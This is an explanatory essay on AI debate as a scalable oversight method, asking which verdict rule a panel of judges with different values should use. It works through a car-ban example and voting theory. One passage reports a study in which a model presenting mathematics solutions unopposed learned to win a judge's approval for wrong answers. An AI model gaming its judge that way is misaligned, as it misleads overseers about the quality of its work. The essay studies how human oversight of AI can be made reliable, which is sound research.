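# How a panel of judges with different values should decide an AI debate

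## How AI debates are judged, and why judges who agree on the facts can still disagree

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning debater. Researchers class the method under scalable oversight, the search for ways that people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

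Most work on AI debate assumes one judge, or several judges who would agree if they all knew the truth. But some questions have to be answered by a group, such as a city council or a court, whose members can accept every fact a debate brings out and still disagree on the answer because they care about different things. Someone then has to choose a verdict rule, the procedure that combines the judges' individual judgments into one verdict.

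### The debate game

In the simplest version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each debater maximises its own chance of winning. Training reinforces the ways of arguing that win. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer, since a well-trained debater should open with the answer it could best defend. The design doesn't force either debater to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one.

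Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alaska's advocate points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bali's advocate replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has heard only a small part of what could be said about the two places, but it is the part that two strong opponents thought would decide the question.

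The case for trusting the winner rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent against an equally skilled opponent, who needs to expose only one flaw. If the claim holds, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and a judge can correctly answer questions well beyond his or her own ability.

"AI safety via debate" supports its claim with a theoretical argument and a small experiment. The argument uses complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited time who checks an answer supplied by one system can handle the problems in a class called NP. The same judge, watching a debate in which both sides play perfectly, can handle PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be far larger. In the experiment, two debating programs saw an image of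 a handwritten digit, while a judging program saw only six of its pixels. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when the opposing debaters chose them. According to the paper, only experiments can settle whether the claim holds for human judges and harder questions.

Neither the complexity argument nor the experiment covers a divided panel. The complexity argument treats the judge as a fixed procedure that labels a statement true or false, so a panel can serve as the judge only after someone has chosen a rule for reaching its verdict. In the experiment, each image shows one digit, so each question has one right answer. Even the holiday question has a right answer of sorts, because there is only one traveller to please. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a version in which one debater objects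 that Bali is too hot, and the other replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold. That reply settles the objection when one person's taste decides the matter, but it would not settle it for five judges with different tastes.

### Error, factual disagreement and value weights

Judges who have read the same debate sometimes reach different verdicts because one of them has made an error, such as losing track of the argument or mistaking a confident tone for evidence. Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion already seemed true. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, which helps because mistakes in different directions cancel out. Irving and Askell cite Condorcet's jury theorem: if independent judges are each somewhat more likely to be right than wrong, their majority is right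 more often than a single judge. They add that judges who are each more likely to be wrong do even worse as a group.

Judges may also hold different beliefs about the facts. For example, one may expect a traffic scheme to cut asthma, while another expects it to move the same cars two streets over. Debate suits this kind of disagreement well because each debater has a reason to produce evidence that would refute the other's factual claims. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges answered correctly 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. In each debate, one debater defended a true statement and the other a false one, on scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well.

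Judges may also weigh the same consequences differently. A judge's value weights are numbers that measure how much each consideration, such as health or freedom, counts for that judge, and they sum to 1. Suppose a debate succeeds completely, so that the judges see through every fallacy and accept the same account of what will happen. Those shared claims about consequences are the settled facts. The differences in value weights remain, and more evidence about consequences cannot remove them, because the judges already agree about consequences.

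### An example: banning cars from a city centre

Take the question of whether a city should ban private cars from its centre. Two debaters argue it out before a panel of five. At the end, all five judges accept the same three effects, measured on a common scale where positive numbers are improvements: +6 for health, −4 for freedom of movement, and −2 for the burden on poorer commuters. Each judge multiplies each effect by the weight that she gives it and adds up the results:

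score = (6 × health weight) − (4 × freedom weight) − (2 × burden weight)

A positive score means "adopt" and a negative score means "reject".

| Judge | Health weight | Freedom weight | Burden weight | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.7 − 1.4 − 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.4 − 1.6 − 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.4 − 1.2 − 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.6 − 2.8 − 0.4 | −2.6 |
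| 5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.6 − 1.2 − 1.2 | −1.8 |

Three judges would adopt the ban, and Judges 4 and 5 would reject it. Judge 1 could check Judge 4's arithmetic and find no mistakes. Judges 4 and 5 also have different reasons for rejecting the ban. Judge 4 objects almost entirely because it limits freedom, while freedom and the burden on poorer commuters count equally in Judge 5's total.

If *h* is the health weight and *f* is the freedom weight, the burden weight is 1 − *h* − *f*, because the weights sum to 1. The score then simplifies to 8*h* − 2*f* − 2. A judge who gives health more than 0.4 will support the ban, and one who gives it less than 0.25 will oppose it, however they divide the remaining weight. Between those values, a judge's decision depends on how she divides the remaining weight between freedom and burden.

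Judges can also disagree about the facts. If Judge 2 believed that the health effect was +4 instead of +6, her score would fall from 0.4 to −0.4 and she would change sides. Good evidence about air quality could change her decision back, but it would not narrow the gap between her health weight of 0.40 and Judge 4's 0.10.

If the city added free bus passes to the proposal, and the effect on poorer commuters went from −2 to +2, Judge 5 would switch to supporting the ban, with a score of 0.6, but Judge 4 would still oppose it, at −1.8. On the original proposal, the opponents' scores are much further from zero than the supporters', so the verdict depends on whether the panel decides by counting votes, adding up scores or requiring agreement.

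### How debate research has treated value disagreement

Irving and Askell noticed this problem early, although they wrote mainly about the values of a single person, which they considered hard enough already. They discuss what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, which is roughly the answer a person would give if she had her biases pointed out to her, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Even then, they expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good. They also cite Graham and colleagues, who argue that political views differ because people give different weights to fundamental moral considerations. The five judges are a simplified version of this idea. Irving and Askell suggest that this kind of analysis could help predict which disagreements will survive reflection.

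Irving and Askell give an AI system two options when it meets such a disagreement. It can choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right, or it can hold off and let people deliberate further. They call inaction a fallback that is hopefully safe, since it leaves the world as it would have been without a powerful AI system.

That is good advice when the action might be catastrophic and waiting does little harm, but it works less well for the car ban. If the city does nothing, the cars stay, as Judges 4 and 5 want, and the health gain that persuaded the other three never arrives. Irving and Askell grant that waiting is not always possible, since a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. The city does have years to decide, but for as long as it waits, it is following one side's answer. There also isn't always an action that everyone accepts, as the bus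 passes show.

They leave open whether teams of judges do better than individuals, and suggest testing majority voting, group discussion and peer review. But their question is about how well teams judge. The members of a team that makes fewer errors may still disagree about values as much as they would if they judged alone.

Since then, researchers have mostly kept value questions out of scope, for a sound practical reason. An experimenter can't test whether debate leads judges to the right answer without knowing the right answer, and Irving and Askell put known true answers at the top of their list of requirements for an experiment. They expected researchers to start with checkable questions and work up to value-laden ones, but seven years later researchers have barely begun to do so.

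*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes questions that involve value judgements. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, and this one concerns an AI system that does AI research inside a company. It covers only conceptual and empirical questions. A typical one is which rule a piece of software should use for caching data.

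The restriction is reasonable for that setting, but the argument depends on it more than one might notice. In the version it posted online, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reasons that human judges' random errors average out over training, so developers need to worry only about systematic errors. Disagreement about values is neither kind of error, because Judges 1 and 4 are not scattered at random around a correct answer and neither is making a systematic mistake.

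The same version allows training to use either an average of several judges' judgements or a sample from them. This choice matters little when the judges only make random errors, but it can matter a great deal when their values differ. If training draws one judge at random for each debate, the answer that most judges favour wins most often, and the debaters learn to open with it. The developers have then adopted majority rule, perhaps without realising it.

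The problem statement in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda similarly assumes that the outputs people rate have a quality that is knowable in theory, even when it isn't immediately apparent. The agenda then treats differences between raters as sources of error, from limited attention to "moral blind spots". It asks whether pooling ratings or letting raters talk first would help, which are sensible questions about error. But someone who gives freedom a weight of 0.7 does not obviously have a blind spot, and the agenda offers no way to tell a blind spot from a minority view.

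*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives recent evidence from mathematics that debate works as a training method. It reports on a Google model trained on competition-style problems, with a weaker AI model as judge. When the model presented its solutions unopposed, it learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy declined after an early peak. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model's accuracy held up. The reward was the average of eight verdicts from the judge on each exchange. Because all eight came from the same judge model, averaging them reduced noise. Averaging the verdicts of eight people who weigh values differently would be the same calculation, but it would settle a conflict between them.

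Kenton and colleagues list subjective value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks where methods like debate are most needed, but they warn that such tasks may behave differently from mathematics. When a question has no objectively true answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or a merely plausible argument.

One exception to the pattern is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), which used debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions of opinion. These questions had no correct answers, so the study measured which debaters persuaded the judge rather than how accurate the judge was. But the same AI model, instructed to remain objective, judged every debate, so the study did not test judges with different values.

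### What the weights leave out

The car-ban example simplifies several things, starting with the common scale. In the example, the judges already agree on the scale, so they can disagree only about the weights. But a debate might establish that a ban would prevent a certain number of hospital admissions and lengthen certain journeys by ten minutes. To turn those findings into +6 and −4, somebody must compare illness with lost time, and that comparison is already partly a value judgement. Irving and Askell make the general point that values and facts do not separate cleanly.

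Judge 4's score of −2.6 is nearly three times as far from zero as Judge 1's 0.9, but that doesn't mean Judge 4 cares nearly three times as much. The scores share a unit because the model, by convention, makes each judge's weights sum to 1. This convention causes no problem when a judge works out her own answer, but it matters a good deal when a verdict rule adds different judges' scores together.

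Irving and colleagues note that debate, which follows one line of argument at a time, works well when considerations combine in a way as simple as addition, but that it is unclear whether it gives the right result otherwise. Many moral views are not additive. A judge may mind the burden on poorer commuters far more if the cleaner air goes mostly to rich residents, and fixed weights cannot express that. Another judge may hold that a city has no right to restrict movement, whatever the gain to health. Giving freedom a weight of 1 would produce her verdict, but it would also wrongly imply that she does not care about health at all. A judge's weights can also change during a debate if an argument persuades her that she has been inconsistent.

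The deepest objection is that some values cannot be measured on one scale. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, and they test whether a person can rank two options by slightly improving one of them. A sixth judge might think the ban neither better nor worse than leaving things alone. In the model her score must then be exactly zero, which she would get from weights of 0.4 on health and 0.6 on freedom. If the health effect rises from 6 to 6.1, her score rises to 0.04, and according to the model she ought to support the ban. A real person in her position may well still be unable to rank the two. If so, she never thought them equally good, and no set of weights describes her.

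Irving and colleagues allow for incomparable options within the debate itself. In their holiday example, a debater may argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare, and the opponent must answer with an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. A single judge can therefore conclude that the question has no clear answer. On a panel, the verdict rule would have to specify whether a judge's "I cannot rank these" counts as half a vote for each side, as an abstention, or as a reason for the panel to give no verdict.

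## What voting theory says about majority, averaging and consensus rules

In the car-ban example, Judges 1, 2 and 3 support the ban, with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, while Judges 4 and 5 oppose it, with scores of −2.6 and −1.8. The familiar verdict rules give different verdicts for these scores.

### The car ban under each rule

Majority rule counts votes, so the panel adopts the ban by three to two. The judges' scores, in order, are −2.6, −1.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so the median score also favors the ban. With two options and an odd number of judges, the median score is always on the majority's side, so majority rule gives the same verdict as following the median judge. Here that is Judge 2. A judge is pivotal if changing her vote would change the verdict. All three judges who voted for the ban are pivotal, but Judge 2 is the closest to changing sides.

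Averaging uses the size of each score as well as its sign. The five scores add up to −2.5, so the average is −0.5 and the panel rejects the ban. Averaging the weights first gives the same answer. The average weights are 0.29 for health, 0.41 for freedom and 0.30 for burden, and 1.74 − 1.64 − 0.60 is −0.5. The results match because all five judges apply their weights to the same effects. If the judges also disagreed about the facts, the results could differ.

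A designer who thinks that Judge 4's freedom weight of 0.70 shifts the average too much might take the median of each weight instead. The medians are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, which give a score of 2.4 − 1.4 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the panel adopts. These medians add up to 0.95, and rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the score to about 0.63 but does not change the verdict.

Consensus rules require more than a bare majority. Neither side has the four votes needed under a four-fifths rule, let alone unanimity, so under either rule the panel falls back on its default outcome, which is whatever happens when the judges don't reach the required agreement. Finally, the panel could draw one judge at random and follow her decision, which gives the ban a 0.6 probability of being adopted.

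| Verdict rule | Original ban | Ban with free bus passes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Adopt, 3 to 2 | Adopt, 4 to 1 |
| Average of scores or weights | Reject (−0.5) | Adopt (0.7) |
| Median of each weight | Adopt (0.6) | Adopt (1.4) |
| Four-fifths | Default outcome | Adopt |
| Unanimity | Default outcome | Default outcome |
| One judge at random | Adopt with probability 0.6 | Adopt with probability 0.8 |

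With free bus passes, the rules conflict much less. Only Judge 4 still objects, so only a unanimity rule would block the plan, although a lottery would let her decide one time in five.

### What each rule assumes

Majority rule gives every judge an equal vote, so Judge 2's slight preference for the ban cancels Judge 4's strong preference against it. Averaging is appealing because it seems wrong to ignore the difference between the supporters' total score of 1.9 and the opponents' 4.4.

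But averaging assumes that a point on one judge's scale means the same as a point on another's, and here the scales match only because of the convention that weights sum to 1. If the designer instead rescales each judge's scores so that the gap between adopting and rejecting is one unit for everyone, the scores become +1, +1, +1, −1 and −1, the average is 0.2, and the panel adopts. The designer can't determine from the debate or the judges' votes which convention is right.

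Economists have argued for most of a century about whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's. Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn individual views into collective decisions, and one of its founders, Kenneth Arrow, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen disagreed, and thought that a planner who ranks policies by people's welfare may legitimately use comparable measurements of it. Sen's defence helps less on a panel of judges, because a judge scores how good or bad she thinks a policy is, not how it affects her own welfare. Even if Judge 4 never drives, she can think the ban is bad enough to score it −2.6. Adding up the strength of people's moral convictions also gives extra say to whoever holds the most lopsided ones.

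Taking the median of each weight avoids that problem but creates another, because it treats the three weights as three separate questions. Take a smaller panel, judging the original ban:

| Judge | Health weight | Freedom weight | Burden weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 |

Two of the three judges reject the ban, Judge A on grounds of freedom and Judge B on grounds of burden. The median rule discards each objection as an outlier. The median weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, a combination no judge holds, and they give the ban a score of 0.6, so the panel adopts it.

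A consensus rule favors a default, which is the outcome that stands when too few judges agree to change it. If the default is to leave the streets as they are, the two judges who oppose the ban prevail over the three who support it. If the council had already passed the ban and asked the panel whether to repeal it, the same judges with the same scores would leave the ban in force. A four-fifths rule is therefore incomplete until someone names the default, and on a closely divided panel that choice decides the case.

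Sometimes there is a good reason to favour one side. Criminal courts presume innocence because they regard convicting an innocent person as the worse mistake. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly recommends inaction as the fallback when people disagree. But an AI debate has no natural default, since the two debaters just offer two answers. A designer who wants a consensus rule must either decide which answer wins when the judges split or accept that some debates will have no winner to reward.

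### When a majority is more likely to be right

The best-known argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. In its exact form, it assumes that one of two answers is correct, and that the judges are independent and equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

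For five judges who are each right with probability 0.6, the chance that at least three are right is the sum of three terms:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

If five judges decide independently and each is right with probability 0.6, their majority is right with probability 0.683. With twenty-five such judges, the probability rises to 0.846. If each judge were right with probability 0.4, a majority of five would be right with probability 0.317, which is worse than asking one of them.

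The assumption that judges err independently is weak even for factual questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), secret ballots do not ensure this independence, because judges who see the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. An AI debate gives every judge the same transcript. Suppose 70% of transcripts are helpful, giving each judge a 75% chance of being right, and 30% are misleading, giving each a 25% chance. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 65.9% of the time, instead of the 68.3% expected if their errors were independent. Adding judges cannot raise this above 70%, because a large panel will almost always get the answer wrong when the transcript is misleading.

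A more basic difficulty with applying the theorem to the car ban is that it requires an answer that is correct whoever sits on the panel and however they vote. Judge 4's facts and arithmetic are sound, so calling her mistaken would require a correct weight for freedom that is independent of what the judges think. Applying the theorem would also require a reason to believe that each judge is more likely than not to land on the correct side of that weight. Without such a weight, neither Judge 4's 0.6 probability of being right nor the figure of 0.683 has any meaning here.

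A defender of the theorem could reply that there are moral facts and that people track them, if imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on jury theorems grants that this is controversial but points out that the theorem doesn't require full moral realism. A standard that a society has already constructed would be enough, as long as it exists before the panel votes. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives an example from the trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. In one community the correct move may be to return at least half, and an outsider can be right or wrong about that. Similarly, five judges could be right or wrong about what most residents would want after reflection, so the theorem would apply to that question. But the council asked a different question, and Judge 4 could answer "adopt" to the one about residents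 while still thinking the ban wrong.

Even if moral facts exist, someone would have to show that the judges are good at finding them, and nobody has known correct answers to check them against on questions such as how much weight freedom deserves. If most people's moral judgment is worse than chance on some question, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

Each judge can still be right or wrong about what follows from her own weights. Philosophers have extended the jury theorem to voters who each judge by a different standard. If the correct verdict for the group is the one that is correct for most members, a majority vote among reasonably competent members becomes more likely to find it as the group grows.

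This helps little on small, closely divided panels. Suppose each of the five judges has a 0.9 chance of voting as her own weights require, and three of them would support the ban if they read their own values correctly. The panel then adopts the ban with probability 0.775, which is lower than the 0.9 for any one judge, because a single slip among the three supporters can reverse the verdict. With 25 judges split 15 to 10, the probability rises to 0.91. These figures also assume majority rule, because they count a verdict as correct when it matches what most judges' values support. If the correct verdict is instead the one with the highest total score, the five judges should reject the ban, and a majority vote gets it wrong even when every judge votes as her weights require. A designer can use the extended theorem to assess how well a rule copes with slips once she has decided what the rule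 is for.

### Arguments for majority rule without a correct answer

Other arguments for majority rule appeal to fairness. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike, so that swapping two people's ballots changes nothing (anonymity).
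- It treats both options alike, so that if every voter switched sides the result would switch too (neutrality).
- It responds to votes: a new vote for an option never hurts it, and breaks a tie in its favour (positive responsiveness).

The theorem is useful mainly because it shows what a designer gives up by choosing a rule other than majority. Giving an expert judge two votes breaks anonymity. A four-fifths rule with a default breaks neutrality, because the default wins with two votes while its rival needs four. Requiring four votes for any verdict and declaring a tie otherwise is neutral, but it breaks positive responsiveness, because the result would still be a tie if one judge changed her mind and the split went from three–two to two–three.

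May's theorem compares only rules that take votes as their input, so it is not an argument against averaging, which takes scores. It also does not rule out the lottery, because it covers only rules that give a fixed result for each set of votes. Drawing a judge at random still treats the judges alike and the options alike. The theorem therefore supports majority rule over other ways of counting votes, but it is consistent with the view that the panel should record more than votes.

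The remaining argument for majority rule is that it treats judges and answers equally. If Judges 4 and 5 complain about losing, the other three can reply that each vote counted the same and that the rule favored neither answer. The losers had the same chance to win as any group of their size, which matters a good deal among people who will never agree about freedom of movement, even though it doesn't show that the ban is right.

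Majority rule also leaves the fewest judges on the losing side. The Rae–Taylor theorem gives each judge a reason to accept the rule in advance. If she is equally likely to favour either option and always has the same amount at stake, majority rule gives her the best chance of getting her way. Both assumptions are questionable. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that when stakes vary, total benefit is highest when each vote is weighted by the voter's stake. If we take the size of each score as the judge's stake, the car ban loses by 4.4 to 1.9. Stake-weighted voting is then the same as averaging, and it requires the same comparison between people's scales.

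The assumption about equal chances fails on a standing panel. If the same five people judged parking fees next month and speed limits the month after, Judge 4 would know in advance that she would usually lose. A lottery would give her view one verdict in five, and the two opponents together two in five, but it would sometimes adopt a position that four judges reject. No theorem establishes whether a permanent minority should sometimes win, but a designer should consider this before treating majority rule as the fair choice for a long series of debates.

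### Why judges exaggerate under averaging

So far each judge has reported her weights honestly, but averaging gives her a reason to misreport them. If Judge 1 claims to care only about health, her reported score rises from 0.9 to 6, the average rises from −0.5 to 0.52, and the panel adopts the ban. Judges 4 and 5 can respond by claiming to care only about freedom, which makes each of their scores −4 and lowers the average to −0.2. If Judges 2 and 3 then claim to care only about health, the average rises to 2.

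By this point the reports no longer show how much anyone cares. Each supporter counts for 6 and each opponent for 4, because the ban's largest benefit is 6 and its largest cost is 4. Averaging has turned into a vote under a rule nobody would have chosen deliberately, in which the ban needs the support of just over 40% of the panel.

Exaggerating does not change the median score. Whether Judge 4 reports −4 or −400, the median is still Judge 2's 0.4. Judge 4 could move it only by reporting a score above 0.4, which would push the result further from what she wants. For a choice between two options, majority rule therefore gives no judge a reason to misreport.

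Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that median rules keep this advantage on some questions with many options. The options must lie along a line, and each judge must have one favourite point and like the others less the further they are from it. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose the city considers a daily charge for cars instead of a ban, and the five judges think the right charge is 0, 2, 8, 10 and 15 euros. The average is 7 and the median is 8. If the judge who wants 15 reports 55, the average rises to 15, the charge that judge wants, while the median stays at 8.

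The protection does not extend to taking the median of each weight separately. In the three-judge panel above, Judge A opposes the ban, but the panel's median weights lead it to adopt the ban. If she pretends to care about poorer commuters by reporting weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 instead of her true 0.3, 0.7 and 0, the median weights become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, the score falls to −0.4, and the panel rejects the ban. A designer who wants to use medians should apply them to the judges' final scores.

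Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that when voters can have any preferences and at least three options can win, every rule that always picks a single winner either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes lets a voter gain by casting a false ballot. The theorem doesn't apply to rules that involve chance, such as the lottery. The judge whom the lottery picks gets exactly what she asked for, so she has no reason to misreport her preference.

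How much this matters depends on how easy manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice notes that voters often lack the information about other people's preferences, or the computing power, to vote strategically. This is a fair defence of many rules but not of averaging, because Judge 1 doesn't need to know anything about her colleagues to manipulate the result. Putting all her weight on health can only help her side.

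### Three or more options

Majority rule has another difficulty once there are more than two options. Suppose the city has three traffic plans, and the debate has settled how each performs on three criteria:

| Plan | Health | Freedom | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Three judges each care about only one criterion. From best to worst, the health judge ranks the plans P, R, Q, the freedom judge ranks them Q, P, R, and the fairness judge ranks them R, Q, P. Two of the three prefer Q to P, two prefer P to R, and two prefer R to Q. Whichever plan the panel chooses, a majority prefers another.

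Condorcet discovered such cycles too. They matter for AI debate because a debate compares two answers at a time. If the panel hears P against Q and then the winner against R, R wins. Starting with P against R leads to Q, and starting with Q against R leads to P. Whoever sets the order of the debates therefore determines which plan wins, even though every verdict is an honest majority decision.

Averaging also fails to pick a winner, because each plan has a total score of 3. Taking the median weight for each criterion doesn't help either. Two of the three judges give any given criterion zero weight, so every median is zero and all three plans tie. Each plan has one judge who ranks it first, one who ranks it second and one who ranks it last, so no rule that treats the judges alike and the plans alike can pick a winner here without using chance.

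Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. With three or more options, no rule that uses only rankings can do all of the following: accept any set of rankings, always produce a consistent group ranking, follow the group when it is unanimous, compare two options without regard to the others, and prevent any one judge from dictating the result. The theorem also applies to one person who ranks options on several criteria. A single judge avoids the problem by using weights, which contain more information than rankings. A panel could do the same, but only by comparing different judges' scales, as averaging does.

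If three judges each ranked three plans at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. The proportion rises with more judges and more options. But real people do not rank options at random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that cycles cannot occur when preferences are single-peaked. For the daily car charge, the median judge's favourite, 8 euros, would beat every other charge in a straight vote.

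Most policies vary in more than one respect. A city can change both the size of a car-free zone and the price of a permit to enter it. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out when a policy like this can survive a majority vote against any alternative. Typically, the policy has to be one judge's ideal, and the other judges have to form pairs who want to change it in exactly opposite directions. For three judges, this usually means that one judge's ideal lies on the straight line between the other two judges' ideals. A slight change in any judge's values is enough to upset this balance.

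Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 what can happen without that balance when each voter prefers policies closer to her own ideal. If every policy loses a majority vote to some other policy, then some chain of majority votes leads from any policy to any other, including to policies that every voter likes less than the starting policy.

The theorem shows what someone with complete control of the agenda could do to voters who answer each question sincerely and never look ahead. It does not show that majority decisions are arbitrary, though people sometimes read it that way. Nor does it predict that a panel will wander like this, and a limit on the number of votes restricts how far it can go. The theorem is also no objection to a single majority vote between two fixed answers. A designer should worry when a series of debates builds up a policy piece by piece, or when the debaters choose their own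 answers from a large space, as they do in the original proposal.

### Judges as a random oracle

The formal theory of AI debate can use randomness to represent judges who give different answers. The 2018 complexity argument treated the judge as a fixed procedure. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) separated the procedure from the human judgment it uses. The procedure is a "machine", a set of instructions such as a plan for reviewing the research on caffeine and learning. At some steps the machine consults an "oracle", a black box that answers yes or no and stands for human judgment. The oracle is random because human answers vary, so asking it the same question twice gives two independent answers.

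The machine's output is therefore random too. To decide a question, the machine must output "yes" with probability above 2/3 when the answer is yes, and below 1/3 when the answer is no. If the probability lies between those limits, the theory's guarantees do not cover a debate on that question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses the same thresholds.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not discuss conflicts of values, but their model can represent one. Imagine a large pool of people, 60% of whom would adopt the car ban after hearing the debate. Each call to the oracle draws one of them at random. Four machines could then put the question to the same pool:

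| Machine's instruction | Probability of "adopt" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one person | 0.600 | Undecided |
| Ask five, adopt if at least three agree | 0.683 | Yes |
| Ask five, adopt if at least four agree | 0.337 | Undecided, just |
| Ask five, adopt only if all agree | 0.078 | No |

The people and the facts are the same in every row. The machines differ only in their instructions, each of which is a verdict rule. Anyone who writes a machine that consults human judgment on a divisive question has to choose a verdict rule, even if the choice looks like a technical detail. The theorems show that debate can reproduce the chosen machine's answer with much less human effort, but not that it was the right machine to build.

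The calculation is the same as in the jury theorem, so the result is again 0.683. But here 0.6 is the share of people who favour the ban, and neither side has to be right or wrong. In this setting, majority voting makes the panel's verdict more likely to match the view of the larger camp.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use majority voting across repeated runs of a protocol. One of their main results guarantees that the honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, and they note that taking the majority outcome of several runs is more reliable than a single run. If the machine that asks one person about the car ban were repeated in the same way, 60% support would become a near-certain "adopt".

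Their protocol does handle disagreement among people carefully at one point. In the caffeine example, a debater claims that a study has a clear flaw and must estimate how likely a person is to agree, say three-quarters. If the opponent challenges the claim, human raters look at the study, and the debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters. Honesty here means describing the division of opinion accurately. On the car ban, an honest debater would report that 60% of people favour it, and the raters could confirm the figure. Such a debate can establish how divided people are and leave the machine's instructions to specify what to do about it.

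The number of human judgments needed to settle a challenge grows with the square of *K*, a measure of how sharply the machine's output reacts to small changes in human opinion. For a machine that asks one person, *K* is about 1. For a majority of five it is about 1.9, because near an even split each extra percentage point of support adds up to 1.9 points to the chance of a "yes". Larger samples raise *K* further, but close questions require them. If support for the ban were 55%, a majority of five would say yes with probability 0.593, which falls short of the 2/3 needed for a decision, and the machine would need 19 draws to pass that threshold. The constants in the published protocol are better suited to a proof than to practical use, since at *K* = 1 they require roughly 20 million samples.

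In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how one AI system, with no opponent, could prove to a person that it has correctly carried out a long task that depends on many human judgments. One of their methods requires the task to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. To make a task robust, they suggest, designers might "ask multiple people and take the majority answer". The person checking the proof can then sample a few answers instead of all of them.

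On a closely divided question, a majority vote may not provide that robustness. When the five-judge panel splits three to two, one changed answer reverses the verdict. Among 1,000 people split 600 to 400, about a hundred would have to change sides, but among 1,000 split 510 to 490, about ten would be enough. Chen and colleagues argue that a result that depends on so few answers is not very meaningful, because human judgment is prone to error. That is persuasive if the 490 are making mistakes. But if they simply care more about freedom, the narrow result accurately records a divided public, and the verdict rule has to settle whether a narrow majority should be enough.

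## Agreeing on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons

When the panel adopts the car ban by three votes to two, the count doesn't show why Judges 1, 2 and 3 voted for it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks divided groups often do well to leave their reasons out. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes courts whose members agree on who wins a case and on a fairly narrow explanation, without resolving their disagreements of principle. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

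### Agreement on cases and agreement on principles

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) gives the example of endangered species. One person wants to protect them because she thinks people have obligations to nature, another because ecosystems depend on them, and a third because an obscure species might yield a medicine. All three can vote for the same law. People can also agree that 60 miles per hour is a sensible speed limit, and that a particular driver broke it, without much of a theory of punishment.

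The lectures open with a remark by Stephen Breyer, a US Supreme Court justice, about the commission that wrote federal sentencing guidelines. Breyer said the commission relied on past practice because it couldn't work out a rational scale of punishments, since there were good arguments pointing in opposite directions. He suggested ranking all crimes by how much punishment they deserve and comparing the list with those of friends, and said the lists would not match.

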